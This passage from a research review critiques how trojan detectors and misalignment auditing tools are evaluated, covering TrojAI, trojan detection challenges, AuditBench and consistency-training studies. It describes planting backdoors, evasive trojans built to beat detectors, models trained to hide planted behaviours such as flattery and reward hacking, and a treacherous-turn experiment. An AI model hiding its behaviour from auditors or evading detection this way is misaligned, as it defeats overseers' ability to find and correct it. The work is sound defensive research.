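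None of the three did significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the leaderboard had leaked little information about the test set. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), NIST's notice at the end of the June 2020 round, reached the same conclusion because several teams had met the target on the holdout models.

This agrees with the Kaggle study, which also found little overfitting to public leaderboards. A small effect could still have gone unnoticed. Reese and colleagues plot the scores without giving the exact values, and show only three groups in one round. If a detector is right about 85% of the time, its measured accuracy on 288 models has a standard error of about two percentage points. An advantage of one or two points on the test set would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance.

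#### Changing the round

Over-specialisation was a much bigger problem. The evaluators took the detectors from three image-classification rounds and ran each one on the models from all three. The Perspecta group had the most consistent results:

| Detectors submitted in | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Good | Slight success | Poor |
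| December 2020 | Good for several detectors | Good | Poor |
| February 2021 | Good for some detectors | Fair for some detectors | Good |

*The Perspecta group's results, as Reese and colleagues describe them.*

Other groups' detectors were more specialised. The detectors that Arm and the University of California, San Diego submitted in December did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the other two rounds. SRI's February detectors did badly on models from both earlier rounds, although SRI had competed in them.

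The evaluators regard the Perspecta group's progress as a success for the programme because its successive detectors worked on more rounds. But by February 2021 the group had seen models from the earlier rounds and could have developed its detectors on them. A fairer test is whether a detector works on models its designers could not have seen. Reese and colleagues describe no detector from August or December that did well on the February models, even though the task was still image classification.

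The holdout set could not have revealed this, because the evaluators built its models the same way as the test models. NIST warns on the leaderboard that the scores apply only to the dataset used and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

### Which trojans did good detectors miss?

The evaluators also studied which properties of a model made detection harder. For each of the better detectors, they trained a decision tree to predict whether the detector would classify a model correctly, based on details of how the model was built. They then estimated how much each detail contributed to the prediction.

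In the February 2021 image round, changing the model's architecture shifted detection accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average. The share of training examples that contained the trigger shifted it by about eight points. In other rounds, a single choice by the builders sometimes made a much larger difference:

| Round | Property of the model | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
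|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising names in text, May 2021 | A trigger labelled "word1" | 47% | 90% |
| Mixed language tasks, January 2022 | A phrase trigger labelled "NERPhrase" | 32% | 86% |
| Finding objects, August 2022 | A trigger that changes an object's label | 67% | 89% |
| Classifying images, September 2022 | Fewer than 15 classes | 76% | 87% |
| Answering questions, August 2023 | TinyRoBERTa architecture | 74% | 88% |

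*Average accuracy of the better detectors. In the first three rows, the models without the trigger include clean ones.*

The detectors in the first row had an average AUROC of about 0.90, but they recognised fewer than half of the models that contained one particular trigger. The detectors would have looked much worse if the evaluators had used that trigger more often, and nobody would have noticed the weakness if the evaluators had left the trigger out.

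In the February 2021 round, detectors did worse on models that were less accurate at their ordinary task, but in the September 2022 round they did worse on the more accurate ones. The reason is unclear because both the detectors and the models had changed between the rounds. The evidence is also thin, since for the February 2021 round the evaluators had analysed around 300 models out of the roughly 900 million combinations they estimated their settings allowed.

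The evaluators also chose which models to release, and trained another 28,235 that they did not use in the rounds. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, some were spares, while others had missed the required standard for accuracy or attack success rate (the behaviour rate on inputs with the trigger). As with Wang and colleagues' organisms, leaving out the ones that hardly work makes sense, but the leaderboard scores then apply mainly to reliable trojans in accurate models, and an attacker may be satisfied with a trojan that works only occasionally.

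### The trigger that completed itself

For the April 2024 round, the evaluators fine-tuned language models to give a fixed response whenever the prompt contained a specific trigger phrase. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". This phrase appeared so often in the training data that the model, given only "mercury", would continue with "laboratory thermometer". An auditor could therefore find the trigger by looking for text that the model completed with unusually high probability.

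Purdue's detector, BAIT, used the same weakness in the planted response. It tries each word or word fragment in the vocabulary as the start of a response, and checks whether the model then gives unusually high probability to every word that follows. BAIT had a perfect AUROC of 1, as did an SRI method that measures memorisation. If half of the 12 test models contained trojans, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of perfectly separating the trojaned models from the clean ones, so each score is unlikely to be luck.

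But the evaluators thought the way they had planted the trojans made them very easy to detect. Their method had left a construction artifact, even though the people who built the models had no interest in making any detector look good. BAIT also did well on more than 100 models that its own developers had fine-tuned, with an average AUROC of 0.98, but the trojans in those models had fixed responses too.

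The evaluators then built models in which the trigger was still a fixed phrase but the response varied. When triggered, the model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product, often one related to the question. It could make up advertisements that were not in its training data, so there was no longer one memorised sentence for a detector to find.

Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They cite the enormous number of possible prompts and triggers that depend on an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The April 2024 round did not test such triggers.

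Removing trojans from language models was also difficult. The evaluators scored each attempt by multiplying the share of the attack success rate it eliminated by the share of the model's MMLU score it preserved. In a leaderboard snapshot from late 2024, the best attempt scored 0.52 and left the average attack success rate at 66%. NIST's example program scored 0.45. These scores overstate how well the programs removed trojans, because clean models automatically received full marks for removal, and a program that changed nothing would still have scored well on them.

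### Trojans that nobody planted

A model can develop something like a trojan by accident. If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, it may come to rely on the grass, and an attacker could exploit this by adding grass to a picture of something else. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans.

Trigger inversion had trouble with clean models because it would find a small patch that changed the model's answer and report a trojan. The evaluators counted these reports as false alarms, which were a major problem throughout the programme.

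Researchers at Purdue developed a method called Ex-Ray to filter them out. Suppose a patch makes a model mistake one kind of sign for another. Ex-Ray compares the internal features the model normally uses to tell the two signs apart with the features the patch changes. If they are largely the same, the patch probably exploits an ordinary difference between the signs, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this filter improved the accuracy of three existing detectors by 2% to 41%.

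The evaluators trained their models to be very accurate and to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. This made planted trojans easier to tell apart from natural weaknesses. But a model from an ordinary supplier may not have been trained as carefully, so a detector could raise more false alarms on it than it did in the leaderboard tests.

These choices suit a programme that is looking for sabotage, but they would be a serious mistake in a test of methods for finding natural misalignment. In TrojAI, "clean" means only that nobody planted a trojan. A detector loses points if it flags a clean model for a real but accidental flaw, so its designers have a reason to make it ignore such flaws. If a safety team trained a detector on deliberately misaligned models and labelled every ordinary model "clean", the detector could likewise learn to overlook the misbehaviour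 the team most wants to find.

Reese and colleagues also conclude that several methods developed for planted trojans can help find and fix accidental flaws. But success with these natural trojans is weak evidence about detecting schemers, because a classifier's reliance on grass resembles a planted patch much more closely than scheming resembles a planted backdoor.

The evaluators also tried to produce a more worrying behaviour, the "treacherous turn", without planting it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this term for an AI that behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. The evaluators trained agents by reinforcement learning in simple environments that contained an observer and rewarded such a turn. No agent learned it, but the evaluators could easily plant similar behaviour by poisoning the training data or by having the agent imitate examples. The agents were far simpler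 than current language models, so this result is weak evidence about whether those models could learn such behaviour naturally.

### What did separating the teams fix?

Reese and colleagues conclude from the programme that a detector that works on images often fails on text, and that adapting it takes considerable work. They also conclude that nobody can yet remove a trojan and be certain that the model is clean. They recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test models before using them in critical systems. They also recommend that organisations check where their data and models come from and monitor the models in use.

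Separating the teams worked best against tuning and selective reporting. A team whose detector failed could not make the test models easier or leave the hard ones out of its results. It could learn little from each score, and the next round had new models. The evaluators also had no detector of their own to promote, so they could treat a perfect score as a sign that the test was too easy. A team that had built both the language models and BAIT would have had less reason to look for the fault in the models' trigger phrases.

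Using a separate team did much less to address construction artifacts. The detection teams received labelled models made with the same recipe as the hidden ones, so a detector could learn the evaluators' model-building habits from the training set and use them on the test set. This is a particular risk for weight analysis, which depends on labelled examples. Publishing fewer models gave the detectors less to learn from, but the 12 published in April 2024 still used the same kind of memorised phrase as the 12 in the test set.

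Separating the teams also didn't remove shared assumptions, because IARPA gave both sides the same description of the threat. In that description, an outside supplier hides a trojan in a model's weights, and a particular trigger sets it off. A detector could top every leaderboard and still miss two other kinds of trojan. The evaluators left out trojans built into a model's architecture, reasoning that a buyer could find those by inspecting the design. They also never tried a textual equivalent of the photo filter, which would change a whole passage instead of adding a word or phrase to it.

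## Do trojan detectors work on kinds of attack they were not built for?

TrojAI's detectors often did badly on a new round of models, even when the task stayed the same. Real attackers have no reason to copy the trojans in those rounds, so a detector also needs to work on trojans its designers did not expect.

An attack family is a group of trojans that share an insertion method, a kind of trigger or a kind of misbehaviour. For example, trojans planted by adding small patches to training images form one family, and trojans planted by altering a finished model form another.

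Researchers can test a detector in three ways, each harder than the last. They can train new models with attacks that the designers already know, as NIST did for its hidden test sets. They can use new triggers from a familiar family, such as heart-shaped patches when the designers had worked with squares. Or they can use a family that the designers did not use at all when developing the detector. For a safety team looking for natural misalignment, even the third test is easier than the real problem, because somebody planted the trojan deliberately.

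### Training on a broad sample of trojans

One way to prepare a detector for unfamiliar attacks is to train it on a wide range of familiar ones. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* with a method called Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD).

MNTD is a small neural network that classifies other models as clean or trojaned. To train it, the researchers made 2,048 clean models and 2,048 trojaned ones, using a single formula to generate random triggers:

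changed input = (1 − m) × x + m × ((1 − a) × t + a × x)

Here x is the original input, m marks the part that the trigger covers, t is the trigger's pattern and a is its transparency. If m covers a small square and a is 0, the trigger is a solid patch. If m covers the whole image and a is 0.9, the trigger is a faint pattern. For each model, a program also chose which wrong answer the trigger should cause and how many training examples to alter.

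The detector doesn't require access to a model's weights. It sends the model ten inputs and classifies the model as clean or trojaned from its outputs. Training adjusts the ten inputs along with the detector, so that clean and trojaned models respond to them differently.

On new models with known attacks, MNTD's average AUROC was over 97% across tasks that included images, speech and film reviews. With triggers in unfamiliar shapes, such as hearts and apples, it was at least 96% on handwritten digits and 89% on photographs.

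The researchers then tested MNTD on three kinds of attack that were missing from its training sample:

- In an **all-to-all attack**, the trigger makes the model mistake each class for a different one, such as a 3 for a 4 and a 4 for a 5. In the training sample, each trojan led to a single wrong answer.
- In a **parameter attack**, the attacker alters a finished model without access to its original training data.
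- In a **latent attack**, the trojan stays inactive until a user fine-tunes the model for a new task. This attack appeared after the researchers first proposed MNTD, so they could not have designed the original method around it.

| Attack | MNTD, digits | MNTD, photographs | Neural Cleanse, digits | Neural Cleanse, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid patch (known) | Over 99% | 92% | 92% | 54% |
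| Faint pattern (known) | Over 99% | 95% | 90% | 57% |
| All-to-all | Over 99% | 99% | 51% | 52% |
| Parameter | Over 99% | 99% | 50% or less | 53% |
| Latent | Over 99% | 93% | 95% | 84% |

*AUROC as reported by Xu and colleagues. "Known" refers to MNTD's training sample.*

Neural Cleanse is an older detector that uses trigger inversion and flags a model as trojaned if one answer needs a much smaller patch than the others. It predictably failed on all-to-all attacks, which have no single target answer. Less predictably, on digits it scored 95% on the latent attack but no better than chance on the parameter attack, although both generate their triggers in the same way. A team that had tried only the latent attack would have concluded that Neural Cleanse could handle new ways of inserting trojans.

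MNTD did much better, but the new attacks partly resembled those it was trained on. The parameter and latent attacks used small square triggers, most of them no larger than the patches in MNTD's training sample. MNTD may have detected how a model with a small-patch trojan responds, however the attacker inserted the trojan.

Training on a broad sample of known trojans does seem to have helped MNTD detect unknown ones. A version trained only on clean models, so that it would flag anything unusual, did no better than chance on the parameter attack, for either digits or photographs.

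A safety team would find it harder to generate such a broad sample of model organisms. A program can vary the position, pattern and transparency of a patch, but no comparable formula covers flattery, sabotage and deception.

### When another team chose the models

Xu and colleagues chose the unfamiliar attacks themselves. A year later, in *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) tested MNTD and other detectors on models from several sources. They built 3,460 models, roughly half of them clean, using 47 trigger patterns and several colour filters. They also used models from NIST and from the Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP) team. ULP is a detector that, like MNTD, learns a set of test inputs.

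Edraki and colleagues also had their own detector. It takes a small batch of images and calculates how to change each one just enough for the model to misclassify it. It then combines these changes into one and applies it to other images. If the model misclassifies at least half of them, the detector reports a trojan. They had found that planting a trojan tends to make a model vulnerable to a single change applied to many images.

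| Detector | Odyssey's photograph models | Three early NIST datasets | Models from ULP's developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odyssey's detector | 99% | 73–85% | About 76% |
| MNTD | 93% | 49–65% | 53% |
| ULP | 69% | 54–63% | 97% |
| Neural Cleanse | 67% | 57–65% | 68% |

*Accuracy as reported by Edraki and colleagues.*

Odyssey's detector and ULP both did best on models their own developers had built. MNTD did little better than guessing on NIST's models, though Xu and colleagues had reported excellent results on their own models.

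The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older detectors, since researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method carefully than their own. Edraki and colleagues did try to help MNTD by giving it access to the models' internals, because in its original form it reached only 64% on their photograph models. The advantage of Odyssey's detector on its own team's models is also less clear than the table suggests, since it scored only about 85% on the two simpler sets.

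The two studies also differ on how well MNTD handles new triggers. In the first study, it still worked on hearts and apples. When Edraki and colleagues used colour filters as triggers, its accuracy fell from 93% to 61%, while their own detector's fell only from 99% to 97%. The results do not directly contradict each other, because Edraki and colleagues trained MNTD on their own models instead of the original broad sample. But they show that how well a detector appears to handle new triggers depends heavily on who decides what counts as new. A heart still covers part of the image, as a square does, while a filter changes all of it.

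Odyssey's detector was only 61% accurate on a later NIST round, in which the evaluators had trained the models to resist adversarial examples. The researchers suspected that this training had changed how the models separate one class from another, which the detector relies on. They also had very few images per class.

Defences that their authors judged sound have often failed when other people tested them.

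### The 2022 challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, had some entrants design trojans and others try to detect them. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describe five tracks, all of them using image classifiers:

| Track | Task | Best baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Separate trojaned models from clean ones | 73.7% AUROC | 99.98% AUROC |
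| Target label | Identify the wrong answer that the trigger causes | 55.7% accuracy | 98.6% accuracy |
| Trigger synthesis | Find the trigger's position and shape | 6.6% overlap | 28.4% overlap |
| Evasive trojans | Plant trojans that three detectors miss | 73.9% AUROC | 49.3% AUROC |
| Final round | Detect trojans made with a leading evasive method | 60.3% AUROC | 100% AUROC |

*In the evasive track, the figures are the highest score any of the three detectors achieved, so lower is better.*

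For the detection track, the organisers trained 3,000 models and withheld the correct answers for the test set. The training and test models contained the same two types of trojan, so this was the easiest of the three tests described earlier. Entrants were not allowed to train extra trojaned models, because that would have favoured teams with more computing power. They therefore could not generate a broad sample of their own, the way Xu and colleagues had.

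Even on this easy kind of test, MNTD scored only 63.4%. The organisers had modified the trojans to make them harder to detect, so a detector can still fail on a familiar type of attack. Three of MNTD's inventors co-wrote the competition report, which makes careless use of the method a less likely explanation for the low score.

The final round appears to test detectors on a new attack, and the results look very encouraging. The organisers used one of the top three methods from the evasive track to make 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them trojaned. Two teams detected the trojans perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a new detector can easily catch an attack that evades every existing one.

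That is good news for defenders who know about an attack and have time to respond. But the older methods, Neural Cleanse and ABS, are a better guide to what a company using a finished detector should expect. They do not need to learn from example models, and they scored 60.3% and 49.0% in the final round.

The winning methods may also be specialised. The teams that came first in the detection track and the final round trained classifiers on the models' weights. Such weight analysis had done badly in TrojAI when the evaluators changed how they built the models. Most winning teams also used different methods for different datasets and model designs, rather than one detector that worked on all of them.

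The evasive track's scoring was flawed because it kept rewarding entrants for lowering a detector's AUROC even below 50%. A detector with an AUROC of 30% is useful, because reversing its answers gives 70%. The winning trojans still beat the organisers' own after allowing for this.

### Triggers that nobody planted

The 2023 challenge moved on to language models. According to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), entrants in one track had to find hidden triggers, and those in another had to provoke undesirable behaviour from a model trained to avoid it.

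Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the trigger track from the entrants' side. The organisers planted 100 harmful outputs in a language model, each with ten different triggers. They gave entrants the model, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and asked them to find the triggers for the other 80. The triggers entrants had to find were therefore new to them, but they could examine the model and had examples of triggers from the same family.

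The organisers averaged two measures to rank the entries. One was the attack success rate, which compares the planted output with what the model writes when it receives an entrant's trigger. The other was recall, which measures how close the entrant came to the real triggers:

recall = average over the real triggers of (similarity to the closest submitted trigger)

Both measures use BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that two texts share and gives a score from 0 to 1.

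The winning team's triggers almost always produced the planted output, with an attack success rate of 0.987, but its recall was only 0.167. Maloyan and colleagues calculate that an entrant could get a recall between 0.14 and 0.17 by submitting random sentences in the style of the known triggers, because some words would match by accident and recall counts only the closest submission for each real trigger. The winners could therefore reliably set off the trojans but had apparently learned almost nothing about how the organisers had planted them.

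The two measures diverged because many different texts can make a model produce the same output. A search for any text with this effect does not favour the planted trigger. The entrants found that slightly changing a real trigger often produced one that worked even better by their measures. The organisers tried to correct this in the models they used for the final test, but it helped only a little.

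The combined score hid most of the problem because it averaged the measures. The winning entry scored 0.58, against 0.09 for the best of the three baseline methods, but about 95% of that lead came from attack success.

An auditor who only needs to know that a model can produce a harmful output may be satisfied with any trigger that works, even if it isn't the real one. A team trying to repair the model should be less satisfied, because training the model not to respond to the triggers they found can leave the real one working, as happened to Hubinger's team in *Sleeper Agents*.

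Maloyan and colleagues also suggest that the organisers may have deliberately made the trojans easier to find. The entrants knew the exact harmful outputs and some of the triggers, whereas someone checking a real model might know neither. Theoretical work suggests that an attacker could plant a trojan that nobody can find without breaking modern cryptography. Researchers have shown this only for very simple models, but Maloyan and colleagues think it might extend to language models.

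One team found a shortcut that may have come from the way the organisers built the test. Its search for the trigger for one output was much faster when it started from a known trigger for a different output, even if the two had nothing in common. The organisers had planted all 1,000 triggers in the same model, so known triggers were available as starting points. An attacker who plants a single trojan would leave no other triggers to start from.

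### Hunting for trojans in spacecraft data

Competition organisers now try to prevent some of these problems. In a 2025 competition, the European Space Agency asked entrants to find triggers in models that forecast readings from a spacecraft. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 217 teams took part.

The organisers fine-tuned 45 copies of one clean model, usually on data containing a hidden pattern. When the pattern appears in the readings, the resulting model repeats it in its forecast. An attacker could use this to make mission controllers expect an event that won't happen. Entrants had to reconstruct the pattern for each model.

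Entrants received the clean model, clean data and the length of the triggers. The organisers withheld the triggers' shapes and the details of how they had planted them. The instructions illustrated one simple trigger, but unlike the earlier challenges, this one provided no training set of solved examples, so entrants could learn less about the organisers' habits.

The organisers also limited what entrants could learn from their scores. The public leaderboard used 15 of the models and the final ranking used the other 30, but only the organisers knew which were which. Each team could submit only three times a day.

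Two of the models tested methods for particular weaknesses. One had no trojan, to check whether a method would falsely detect one. The other had a random, rapidly changing trigger that nobody could have guessed.

The score was the average error as a fraction of the trigger's range, with 0 for a perfect reconstruction. The winner scored 0.044 and the organisers' own method scored 0.150. Submitting no triggers would have scored 0.173. Only half of the teams did better than that, and several of those had reused another entrant's public solution.

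The winner assumed that a person had designed the triggers, so they would probably have simple shapes. The winning method tried 35 candidates, including steps and square waves, and then refined the best one. This is a mild case of shared assumptions, since the entrant correctly guessed that the organisers would favour simple shapes. But the method did not depend entirely on that guess, because it also reconstructed the random trigger accurately. The second-placed team struggled with that trigger because its method smoothed out rapid changes.

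The test for false alarms was weaker. It included only one model without a trojan, which is too few to estimate how often a method would raise a false alarm. The second-placed team's search also never settled on an answer for that model, so the team entered zero by hand.

The organisers also made choices that probably favoured the entrants. They discarded triggers that the model did not learn properly, and mostly avoided trigger shapes that would work equally well if shifted slightly earlier or later. This made the scores easier to interpret, but an attacker might prefer the shapes they avoided.

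Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge that the competition covered a single attack scenario. Every trojan copied its trigger into the forecast, and every trigger had the same length. The private models could show whether a method worked on new triggers, but not on a new kind of trojan. For future competitions, the organisers recommend more complicated links between trigger and response, several triggers in one model, and many more models. They could also keep one kind of trojan off the public leaderboard and use it only in the final ranking, so that no team could tune its method to it.

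## How many different model organisms does a convincing test need?

Testing a fix on 56 model organisms amounts to 56 independent tests only if the organisms have nothing relevant in common. Usually they share a base model, a recipe or a planted behaviour, so their results tend to agree. The 56 organisms may then provide only as much evidence as about 20 independent ones, and less if one team built them all. Variety also matters because a training method can reduce one kind of misbehaviour and increase another.

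### Fourteen behaviours, each planted four ways

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces a suite of 56 models for comparing tools that find hidden behaviour. Each model is a version of Llama 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others depend on the context. For example, some models give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

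To instil each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. They trained others on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the models then admitted their behaviour too easily. In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained ones on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used conversations with the confessions edited out. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, and reduced the rates to about 2% and 1%. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gives 56 models.

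An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with SFT against confessions, but only 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO.

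The best tool had another language model write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. With this tool the agent succeeded 58.0% of the time, compared with 35.5% when it could only chat. On document-trained models it succeeded more than 80% of the time, probably because continuing a document resembles how those models learned their behaviour. On transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. A team with only document-trained models would have greatly overestimated how well the best tool works.

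### Tools that work alone but don't help an investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by having a language model judge whether the tools' output contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent ignored a tool, as it did with plain text completion in two thirds of the investigations that offered it. Other tools distracted it. Steering a model towards honesty often made the model admit to misalignment it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Its success rate with this tool fell to 22.3%. The agent also sometimes misread good evidence. One model became more and more excited as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy even though it had received summaries that described the behaviour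 directly.

Adding organisms wouldn't close this gap. A company that wants to know whether a tool improves its audits has to test the tool with the investigator that will use it, because a more capable agent than Haiku might make better use of the same evidence.

### What the 56 models have in common

AuditBench varies the behaviour, the planting method and the training against confessions, but keeps almost everything else fixed in its main results. All the models start from Llama 70B, use the same fictional identity and learned from data that Claude models wrote. One team planted every behaviour explicitly, using LoRA adapters of the same rank. The researchers also released versions built on a smaller Qwen model, which the main results don't cover.

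Models in such a suite can easily share a flaw. In the first version of the KTO data, for example, an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. Models trained on them sometimes continued past the end of an answer and invented the user's reply. The researchers found this fault in 2,240 of the agent's transcripts, all but five of them from KTO models. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. They could find this flaw because it was visible in the transcripts and absent from half the suite, whereas a flaw that affected all 56 models equally would have been much harder to notice.

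The researchers had also used 12 of the models, covering six behaviours, to adjust their tools. The paper presents one of these 12, which expresses scepticism about AI regulation, as an example of a tool making the difference. The agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 attempts by chatting and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But the researchers had chosen the autoencoder's settings partly by how well it worked on this model. The eight behaviours not used for tuning provide a fairer test.

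### One training method, four different answers

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts, or to agree with itself across repeated attempts. In one version, the model answers a prompt three times and then trains on the answer it was most confident in. Developers like such methods because they need few human labels. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tested seven of them on organisms with four planted behaviours:

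| Planted behaviour | Runs in which it became less common | Average change under ACT | Runs in which it became less common, 70B models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | 10 of 10 |
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | 0 of 10 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 points | 9 of 10 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | 4 of 10 |

*ACT (activation consistency training) makes a model's activations on a prompt with a misleading cue match those on the same prompt without it. The researchers did not test ACT on the 70B models.*

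ACT reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs, so a team that had tested it only on that behaviour would have recommended it, while a team that had tested it only on sycophancy would have warned against it. Pooling all the runs would also have been misleading, because misbehaviour became less common in 52% of them, which looks like no effect.

The starting model mattered too. Five of the methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points on Llama 8B before chat training, but they had almost no effect on the chat version of the same model.

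The researchers suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is already stable. Sycophantic answers follow much the same template of validation and praise, while reward hacking takes many forms and is easier to disrupt. This is plausible, but the sycophancy organisms had also learned from only about 20 examples, all of them problems about greatest common divisors, while the others had learned from hundreds or thousands. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the behaviour from the effect of how the organisms were trained.

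Earlier researchers had found that ACT and a related method, BCT, reduce sycophancy in ordinary models. The 2026 study attributes its different result to its organisms, which were often sycophantic even without the misleading cue, so there was no honest answer for the training to copy. A fix for a mild natural tendency may therefore fail on an organism with an extreme form of it.

Some of the improvement on reward hacking may also have come from damage to the models. Models trained with ACT and BCT averaged 0.28 and 0.26 on MMLU, where guessing gives 0.25, while models trained with the other methods scored about 0.52. In a control experiment, training models on their own most likely answers made reward hacking less common in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment less common in 80%. Much of the benefit may therefore not depend on consistency.

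### Do other studies find the same disagreement?

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested fixes on two behaviours in two base models. One organism cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt hinted at a wrong answer. The researchers counted how often a question that the organism had answered correctly without the hint got the hinted wrong answer with it:

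| Fix | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 6.6% | 74.8% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 1.6% |

*Rate of following the hint. Lower is better.*

Reinforcement learning almost removed the cheating from one model but did nothing useful for the other. Gradient ascent, which trains a model away from its bad answers, seems to have worked best at stopping Qwen from giving the hinted answers, but Qwen then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly.

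PEARL, the team's own method, has the model practise recovering from answers that the organism had begun badly. It worked on both base models and, according to He and colleagues, on an organism with emergent misalignment. Supervised fine-tuning also worked on both base models, so a fix's results don't always differ across organisms. On the Qwen cheating organism, the effect of supervised fine-tuning lasted longer than PEARL's when the researchers heavily retrained the model on the original bad examples.

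Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, also tested a detection method on models they hadn't built. Their method trains a small share of a model's weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour, even if hidden, should learn it faster than one that doesn't.

The method worked on five of the team's own organisms and on seven from the Qwen version of AuditBench, which the team chose because they showed their behaviour clearly. It also detected two behaviours that nobody had deliberately planted: apparent emotional distress in Google's Gemma and false claims of having run code in a newer Qwen model. These two detections are much stronger evidence than another 12 organisms from the same team would have been. But the best share of weights to train varied. Training 3–10%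 gave the clearest separation from the controls for most of the team's own organisms, compared with 10–20% for AuditBench and 15–25% when the team compared Gemma with other companies' models. An auditor who had chosen a setting using the first group and kept it might have missed some of the later behaviours.

### What can a team conclude from no failures?

Suppose a team decides in advance what counts as a failure, tests its fix on *n* independent organisms and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

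upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures across 56 independent organisms, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 5%. If only AuditBench's 14 behaviours count as independent, the bound is about 19%. To get it below 1%, a team would need 299 independent organisms with no failures.

The truth for AuditBench probably lies between 14 and 56, because models with the same behaviour are related but not identical. Let *v* be the variance of a single result and *ρ* the correlation between any two models that share a behaviour. The average of four such results has a variance of v × (1 + 3ρ)/4, compared with v/4 if they were independent. The correlation therefore makes each model worth less by a factor of 1 + 3ρ. For *n* models in families of *m*:

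effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation is 0.6, AuditBench's 56 models count as 56/2.8, or 20, independent models, and the bound is about 14%. This bound is approximate because its formula assumes independent tests. The 0.6 is invented, but a team could estimate the correlation for its own method from its results on each model.

| Behaviours | Models per behaviour | Total models | Effective sample size | Upper bound after no failures |
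|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 14 | 14 | 19% |
| 14 | 4 | 56 | 20 | 14% |
| 14 | 100 | 1,400 | 23 | 12% |
| 28 | 2 | 56 | 35 | 8% |
| 56 | 1 | 56 | 56 | 5% |

*Assuming a correlation of 0.6 between models with the same behaviour and none between the others.*

Adding more than a thousand models with the same 14 behaviours would help less than spreading the original 56 over 28 behaviours.

Even this is too optimistic if models with different behaviours are also correlated, as they may well be when they share a base model and a builder. Adding a correlation of 0.1 between them reduces the 56 models to an effective seven and raises the bound to about 35%. Nobody can estimate this second correlation from the suite alone, because it has no models with a different base model or builder for comparison.

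The same problem affects the significance tests in the consistency-training study. Its 108 organisms are 27 versions of each of four behaviours, and the versions differ only in base model and random seed. For sycophancy, the researchers report a probability of about 1 in 60 billion of getting such a one-sided result by chance. But that calculation treats 174 runs as independent when they reuse the same 27 organisms, all made from the same kind of mathematics problem. The effect on these organisms is probably real, but the calculation provides little evidence about whether it would appear in sycophantic models made some other way.

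### Failures that the sample doesn't cover

The upper bound applies only to models like those in the sample. Builders can't sample misaligned models at random because there is no list to draw from, so they choose the behaviours they have thought of and know how to plant.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows what a narrow sample can miss. It covers three common ways to prevent or reduce emergent misalignment: diluting the bad training data with harmless data, training afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when not asked. All three could appear to work on standard test prompts. But the models became broadly misaligned again when a prompt resembled the original training data or, with inoculation, the instruction used in training. A team could have run the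 standard test on hundreds of organisms, seen no failures and calculated a very low upper bound on the failure rate.

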